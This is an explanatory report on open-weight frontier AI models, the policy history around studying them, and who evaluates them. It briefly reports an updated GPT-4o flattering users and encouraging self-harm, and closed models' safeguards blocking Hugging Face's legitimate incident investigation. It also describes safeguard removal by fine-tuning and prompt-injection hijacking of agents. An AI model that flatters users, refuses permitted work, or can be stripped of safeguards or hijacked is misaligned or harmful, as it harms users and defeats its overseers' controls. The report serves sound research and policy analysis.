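# Public Research Funding on the Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight Frontier AI Models

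## What is an open-weight frontier model, and what is disputed about releasing one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead run on a company's computers, and users send text and get text back without having access to the model itself. But a growing number of developers, many of them Chinese, now publish models that come within months of the best ones that companies keep private. Governments have to act with little evidence about whether this does more good than harm, and their advisers have repeatedly urged them to fund research on the question.

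### Weights, and degrees of openness

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The weights hold what the model has learned, including its refusals, and a fairly short program can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

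A developer can share less than that file, or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes roughly the following range.

| What the developer shares | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read about the model | Google's Flamingo |
| An app or website | Use the model through that app | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
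| An API that allows further training | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| The weights | Download, run, inspect and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also study how the developer made it | BigScience's BLOOM |

Models in the first four rows are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights and users can access the model only through the developer's own or licensed services. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and documentation as well as its weights.

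Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the standard definition of open source AI requires an account of the model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided one. Its example of a fully open model is a national one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released in full. Licences also vary. Moonshot lets anyone use, change and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. For researchers, the missing data is usually the bigger obstacle, because someone with only the weights can test what a model does but will struggle to find out where it learned to do it.

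"Frontier" means at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to open-weight models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the best in existence, and it doesn't cover other open models. Nearly all the models people download are far too small to be part of the dispute. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, held almost three million of them by the end of July 2026, and models with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for 1% of all downloads of models whose size is known, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

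### What changes when the weights go public

Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed-weight model for its first twelve days. Moonshot offered it through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, the company could see how customers used the model, close their accounts, change the model or shut it down. It can still do this on its own service, but not with copies that other people run.

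Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders examine its internal workings, which some safety research requires and an API alone does not allow. They can keep using the same version for years, and they can run it on their own machines without sending medical or legal records to another company. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, to suit a minority language or a specialised job such as legal drafting. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, among 2026 papers on language models that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one.

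*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several things a developer loses when it releases a model's weights, starting with the ability to monitor use. A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but it receives no information from copies running on other people's computers.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to repair or withdraw the copies people download. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month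 when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. A hosting site can delete the model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but deletion doesn't affect copies people already have.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Many releases have probably done no harm. But if a developer or regulator is unsure about a model and expects to know more in six months, releasing it now removes the option of keeping it closed at that point, while waiting still allows a later release.

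Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards in two ways. First, many closed services run separate programs that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use such programs. Second, further training can undo the model's own refusals, although these are harder to remove. Tse and colleagues point to findings that even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the job laborious. Attackers still succeed at a high rate in getting closed models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Open and closed models therefore seem to differ by degree in how well their refusals hold up, but the difference is close to absolute in the developer's ability to monitor use and withdraw the model.

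Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's release from practical access to it. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment took at least $200,000 worth of specialist chips, before the cost of servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters. Most people who use a model of that size will therefore rent it from a cloud company, which can monitor and filter its use in the developer's place if it chooses to. Because of the expense, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost also keeps many university laboratories from studying those models.

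### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Most open-weight frontier models are Chinese. The four most important families are Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the most capable open-weight models. By early December, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models and was about three months behind the closed frontier on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Bots and automated software inflate such counts, but the report found the same trend in the other usage data it examined.

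The list of American open-weight models has grown quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were the company's first open-weight language models since 2019. In 2026 the chip maker Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling. The newest is Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that Amazon released on 1 December (Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026). It leads the American open-weight models and trails the closed frontier by about six months on Raschka's measure. In Europe, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

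Open models are hard to classify by country. By Hugging Face's count, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Companies are also hard to label as open or closed. Alibaba gives some Qwen models away but sells Qwen4-Max only through its API. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max among the best closed-weight models, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series.

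### The dispute, and how to frame it

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads an expensive technology beyond a few rich firms and countries, lets outsiders find flaws that a developer missed or kept quiet about, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that made similar arguments and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while granting that the risks were "real and distinct". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported the letter and also describes a case that supports it. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers, the safeguards on closed models mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Critics answer that attackers get those tools too, that nobody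 monitors how they use them, and that no one can take back a mistaken release. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to the letter within days that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Others reject the choice between open and closed altogether, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* does.

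Much of the dispute over releasing an open-weight frontier model depends on what the release adds to what is already available. Suppose a hardware shop that sells bolt cutters opens in a town that already has three hardware shops. Its marginal risk is the thefts that would not have happened without it, so a theft committed with its bolt cutters does not count if the thief would otherwise have bought a pair next door. Its marginal benefit is the repairs that people could not otherwise have made. Both are small in this town, but both would be large if the same shop, with the same stock, opened in a village sixty miles from the nearest rival.

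The marginal risk of an open-weight release is, likewise, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and existing open models. Marginal benefit has to be measured against the same baseline. A comparison is not legitimate if it measures a model's harms against everything already available and its benefits against a world without AI, or the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a known weakness of this method. If each release adds only a little risk to the last, every one can look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially. Estimating marginal risk and benefit is harder than defining them, and needs research of its own.

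### Public research and independent research

Research can be public or independent without being both, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. Public research is funded by taxpayers. Research is independent if its funders and authors have no stake in the model and nobody with such a stake can block its publication.

Government laboratories are the clearest example of publicly funded research that may not be fully independent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models with public money. They answer to ministers or cabinet secretaries, who may want a domestic industry to grow or a foreign rival's products to look unsafe, and may prefer to delay awkward results. University research may also lack independence if a developer pays for the study, supplies the computing power, or asks to see the text before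 publication. A charity with no holdings in AI could fund fully independent research without public money.

Work that fails the test can still be good. The framework by Tse and colleagues is careful and useful, although three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models that such a framework would govern. But readers cannot easily tell when a stake has shaped a result. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models. Ergo came first among the open models on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public tests, with Kimi K3.1 Pro first on the other eight. Amazon considers its internal tasks more objective because it kept them out of Ergo's training, and that may be right. But Amazon chose the tasks, and outsiders cannot check whether they favor Ergo because they do not have access to them.

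## What research on openness have governments been advised to fund, and what did they do?

The most detailed official advice on open-weight models came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In July 2024, NTIA advised the President that the government should study the risks and benefits of these models and support outside research on them. The administration that had requested the advice left office six months later. The next administration has promoted American open models and tested some Chinese ones, but none of its main published orders and plans sets up research on whether open release does more good than harm.

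### The 2023 order and the consultation

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society about publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models", and then to send the president a report with recommendations. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had built in safeguards.

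The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a request for comment in February 2024, received 332 replies and held two public events. It based its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), largely on this input, so the report reviews existing evidence and opinion and contains no new experiments.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

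NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of model weights, monitor the models closely and build the capacity to respond, or leave openness alone or even subsidise it. It concluded that there was too little evidence on marginal risk to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and recommended close monitoring.

In 2024 it argued against restricting weights, partly because outside researchers learn about models by using and examining them, so a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed to decide whether a ban was wise. Similarly, it argued against a hands-off policy because officials who did not follow the technology would struggle to understand new risks or reduce them.

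NTIA recognised that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open-weight model, because a release is so hard to undo. It warned that without better research and monitoring, the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released models with the dangerous ability. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. A government that followed the advice not to restrict weights, but not the advice to build that capacity, would end up with the hands-off policy that NTIA had rejected.

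### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA divided the work into three steps, starting with collecting evidence. It wanted the government to standardise audits of AI models and to require them where it had the authority. It was especially interested in audits of the best closed models, because their capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. It also wanted officials to decide which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish as much of the results as possible.

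NTIA advised the government to do some research itself, for example on the Department of Energy's supercomputers, and to support external research on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and on ways to reduce the risks. It suggested direct grants, including through the National AI Research Institutes, which are university-led centres funded by the National Science Foundation and its partners. It also suggested giving such work priority in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then only a pilot scheme to provide researchers with computing power, data and models. NTIA asked for work on how AI changes people's behaviour, on privacy and on law, as well as on weapons and cybersecurity. It separately recommended incentives for research on how open models could promote human well-being.

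In the second step, officials would evaluate the evidence. They would track how long open models take to match closed ones, because that is how long they have to make policy. They would also need better ways to identify which models deserve attention. The 2023 order relied partly on parameter counts, which NTIA pointed out quickly go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, fell below the order's threshold, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. NTIA wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers for this work.

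The third step was to act, by restricting weights or taking other measures, once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA included an example, as an illustration rather than a proposed rule, about the risk that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon. Officials would track how much training a person needs to succeed with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Each combination has its own possible responses. If someone with a relevant master's degree could succeed with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If success took a doctorate and materials from a lightly regulated supplier, they would do nothing.

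Placing a model in NTIA's example grid requires testing what people of different skill levels can achieve with it. NTIA also expected experts to judge how much the model adds, which requires a baseline. The grid has sixteen boxes for a single risk, and NTIA wanted to cover a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones.

### What survived the change of administration

President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and the policy database AGORA now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation ended the policy that NTIA's non-binding recommendations were meant to support.

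The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the decision to release a model to its developer and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It gave NTIA, which had earlier advised the government to study open models, the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

A government can reasonably pursue both policies, and NTIA itself had recommended supporting openness while monitoring the risks. But a mandate to promote open models produces adoption figures and lists of obstacles to adoption. It gives nobody a reason to look for evidence that a release was a mistake, whereas a mandate to study the models has to allow for that finding.

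NAIRR survived because the Action Plan also backed it, but for a different purpose. NTIA wanted NAIRR to give priority to research on the risks and benefits of powerful models, while the Action Plan called for it to widen access to computing in general. Under the Action Plan's approach, a university team can still use NAIRR to study open release, but it has to come up with the project itself and win computing time in competition with every other kind of AI research.

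NTIA had also counted on the US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. A future secretary could therefore presumably rename or close it. CAISI has kept testing models, and its best-known work on open-weight models is on Chinese ones. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

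The government has probably followed the recommendation to measure that lag more closely than any other. Officials can use the lag to estimate how much warning they will get before an ability becomes public, but not how much harm or good the release will do.

### The 2026 order and the reported exemption

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

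This resembles part of what NTIA had in mind, since officials would measure a specific danger and compare it with a threshold. But the order covers only one danger and does not provide for weighing benefits. The measurements are classified, although agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate. NTIA had wanted test results to be as public as possible, partly so that outsiders could learn from them.

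Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended access. The National Law Review reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. NTIA had named export control law as one possible basis for restricting weights. The Anthropic case shows that the government can use this law quickly, but a similar letter to the developer of an open-weight model would come too late to restrict weights already published.

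The June order does not mention open-weight models. In August several news outlets reported that the administration had decided to leave them out of the testing programme. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, White House officials told leading American AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* carried the same story, attributing it to people who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe a broader exemption, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that it reportedly covers American companies' models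 too.

No public document confirms any of this. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Several newsrooms reported the exemption, so it is probably real, but its terms are unknown to outsiders. It might depend on a model's licence, price or abilities.

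If the exemption exists, it probably makes little difference for Chinese models. The programme is voluntary, and Moonshot and DeepSeek seem very unlikely to give American intelligence officials an unreleased model. CAISI can download their models once they are public. The exemption could matter more for American models. OpenAI or Amazon could easily give the government 30 days with a model before publishing its weights, which is the only time a bad result could still stop the release.

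Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection applies to compulsory rules, but the testing programme is voluntary. A better defence may be that the June order was written for companies that give a model to a few trusted partners before wider release. A developer that publishes weights immediately has no such stage, but the government could still offer it a test on other terms.

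### The bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its research title would write NAIRR into law, create a programme of testbeds for evaluating AI systems, release more government data for AI training and fund prize competitions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists no study of open release among these provisions. Researchers could use the testbeds or NAIRR for such a study, but would not be required to.

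The draft would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report within a year on "model weight, data center, and open source security", but the report would not cover companies that publish their weights on purpose. The model-weight part concerns how well companies protect their weights from theft. The open-source part concerns ordinary software, including whether its maintainers have enough resources and how exposed it is to attacks through its suppliers.

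The draft's definitions count releasing a frontier model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This could produce useful evidence, because the developer would have to assess the release before it happened. But the developer would write the assessment itself, and the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers foreseeable events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fraud and harassment would mostly fall below that threshold, however common they became.

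Information that companies contribute to the testbeds and label confidential would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the agencies could publish only combined results with identifying details removed. Companies may not take part without these restrictions, but outside researchers could not easily check a finding about a particular model.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte said the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers,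 and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's plans for AI policy are still unclear.

H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, is the only one of these bills devoted to open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and it passed a House subcommittee five days later. Its official title refers to supporting "the adoption and use" of American open models. The Commerce Department would identify barriers to adoption, work with American companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete.

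The only research in the bill is on foreign models. Evans's office says in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that the department would assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, risks to personal data, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the results and compare the foreign models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

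Public answers to these questions would be valuable, but the bill would have officials look for risks in foreign models and for competitive strength in American ones. An American open-weight model with equally weak safeguards would escape the risk assessment, even though anyone in the world could download it. The comparison also cannot show marginal risk, because American open models are only part of the baseline. Many large American open models are also adaptations of Chinese ones, which makes them hard to classify. The bill counts a model as American only if Americans developed it and made it available, and it excludes models that adversary countries developed. A Chinese model that an American company has trained further could arguably be classified either way.

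### What international bodies say is unknown

The international reports on AI describe the gaps in the evidence more broadly than NTIA did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is now solid real-world evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Evidence on other risks, especially those that may come with future abilities, relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The argument over open-weight frontier models is largely about these other risks, since the worst outcomes people fear from a release have not happened. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it predates Kimi K3.

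The United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI, with experts from every region. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, and is concerned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The United Nations (2026) said when it announced the report that governments were making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. If that report covers open release, the panel will have to rely on studies others have funded by then.

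The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came closer to the specific question with *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers. It lists benefits and risks that it calls illustrative, and recommends considering marginal benefits and risks as part of a wider assessment. This helps governments work out what to ask, but the guide does not estimate how large the marginal benefits and risks are, which a minister would need to know to judge whether a particular release is worth it.

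A later OECD paper found a positive and statistically significant relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth across 33 countries, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. This is some evidence that openness has economic benefits, but it is weak evidence about frontier weights. The OECD measured openness by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and most of that activity has nothing to do with publishing a frontier model. Countries with many skilled programmers may also contribute more and grow faster for other reasons.

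## Who studies openness now, and why is so little of the work independent?

The United States has no programme devoted to the question, so most knowledge about open-weight models comes from people who had their own reasons to test them. The companies that publish the models do much of the testing, and government institutes, university groups, non-profits and small private firms do the rest. Outside testing grew quickly in 2026, but most of it measures what a model can do. The studies that come closest to measuring what a particular release adds were done by the companies that wanted to release the model.

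### Who does the testing, and who pays

Developers pay to test their own models. One of the most thorough examples is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), on gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning, and compared the result with other open and closed models. Outsiders could not have done this before the release without OpenAI's help because they did not have the model. Only OpenAI could postpone the release, and it did so in July 2025 to leave time for more safety tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with similarly capable models and presented no comparable tests.

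Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, which can work fast. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. Public money also reaches universities. The Dutch Research Council supports the European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records how much developers disclose. Its entry on Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's earlier models, links to a paper, a model card and a licence, and notes that there is no code. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, an open-source tool that simulates a variety of attacks on a model in a standard way. Researchers in Canada built it and hope other groups will improve it.

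Philanthropy supports some of the non-profit work. *Canary* is a joint project of the research institute RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its main funder is The Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED. *Canary* aims to assess models during development, so it needs developers' cooperation. It covers frontier AI in general, and open release is not among its stated subjects.

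Private evaluators also publish results. At the start of December 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks, including one on how often instructions hidden in a document or web page can hijack an AI agent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. The company is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia. The partnership doesn't seem to have led to favorable results for Nvidia, whose open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model on the hidden-instruction test, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

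Institutional labels are a poor guide to independence, partly because people from different kinds of institution often write papers together. Casper and colleagues are a group of 22. Four have posts at AISI, one works for Hugging Face, whose website depends on developers continuing to publish models, and most of the others are at universities or non-profits. Many readers would call their paper independent, but the Hugging Face connection counts slightly against it under the stricter test of having no stake in the models.

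### What developers report about their own models

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers had written about safeguards. Using Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025, they selected the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a general-purpose model that year. They read the technical report or model card (the documentation page that accompanies a release) for each organisation's most-downloaded model. They did the same for six image and video generators, most of which earlier research had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. They checked the documents for mentions of five kinds of safeguard that remain relevant once the weights are public.

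| Safeguard | Language models that mention it (of 10) | Image and video models that mention it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to undo | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace a model and its descendants | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the six mentions of data curation, IBM's for Granite 3.3, was a dedicated section. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 each gave the topic one to three sentences. Some of the longer passages covered safety training late in the process, but filtering the original training data is probably what makes a safeguard last. OpenAI ran the only tampering evaluation, on gpt-oss.

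Casper and colleagues recorded how much each document said without judging whether the methods worked, and they did not intend the survey as a scorecard. Developers may do things that they never write down. Choosing models by downloads also favours small ones. The ten include LLaDA-8B, a research model with about eight billion parameters, whose developers had little reason to worry about frontier risks. Thin reporting still causes problems for researchers. Some teams have found that filtering training data greatly reduces a model's knowledge of biological risks, while OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say these results are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

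The survey describes the situation in October 2025, and little changed over the following months. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for the weights that Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba had released. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but others can check this finding fairly easily. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Casper is one of the paper's four authors, so the two surveys probably share assumptions about what developers should do.

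Documents that do mention safety are often too vague to use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the presence of safety language in a model card is more closely related to who developed the model than to how popular it is. Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe the developer's tests, the failures observed, or the conditions under which safeguards failed. Many also omit whether the model was trained on the output of another company's model, so users can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

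At least two later releases would have added entries to the table. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the lab made versions of its Inkling models that comply with harmful requests and tested their capabilities. The lab also gave four outside organisations early access to look for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and signs that the model would act against its operators. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

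This marginal-risk argument is more than most developers offer. But Thinking Machines chose the testers and summarised their findings. It also used existing open-weight models as its main baseline, so its conclusion depends on those releases having been acceptable. The company concedes that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

The other release came from Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing a safety framework. In August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5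 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after the two weeks of safety evaluation. This was a very short staged release. Z.ai said the delay would let it test and strengthen its controls.

### What outsiders have managed to do

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and several have tested GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it offensive hacking tasks and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability.

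*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found more uneven performance. The model solved none of the challenges in a suite that requires carrying an attack through many steps, often getting through the early stages but failing to build on them. Irregular placed its overall hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged it less reliable. CAISI also found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Two organisations using separate tests reached roughly the same answer soon after the release, which is good evidence that the answer is right and gives a minister a much stronger basis for decisions than Z.ai's word alone.

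Very small groups can contribute too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and was published on 10 August, two weeks after the weights were due out. It covers honesty, persuasion, refusals, knowledge that could be misused, and whether the model detects that it is being tested. Agarwal ran K3 both through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and from the published weights on another company's computers, with reasoning off and no filter.

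Comparing a developer's service with its downloadable weights is sensible because the two can behave very differently. But the two setups differ in host, reasoning and filter, so a gap between them can't by itself show which of the three caused it. Separating them would take more runs, and therefore more money. The three models in the comparison group were also varied, and GPT-4o was well over a year old by then. The audit is independent in the sense that Moonshot could not have stopped it, but one person's audit is a weak basis for a decision about a frontier model.

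### Whether there really is a shortage

Government testing in 2026 qualifies the usual claim that research on open-weight models is scarce. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities while Moonshot still held the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). UK AISI, which has tracked such abilities in frontier models since 2023, also compared leading open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A government is now likely to test a leading Chinese open model within weeks. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues could fairly write that the public had to take some developers' word about their models.

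Research that uses open-weight models is also plentiful. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. A paper that examines Qwen's internals to learn how refusals work could not have been written without open release, so it is evidence of a benefit. But it doesn't estimate the benefit or compare it with any harm.

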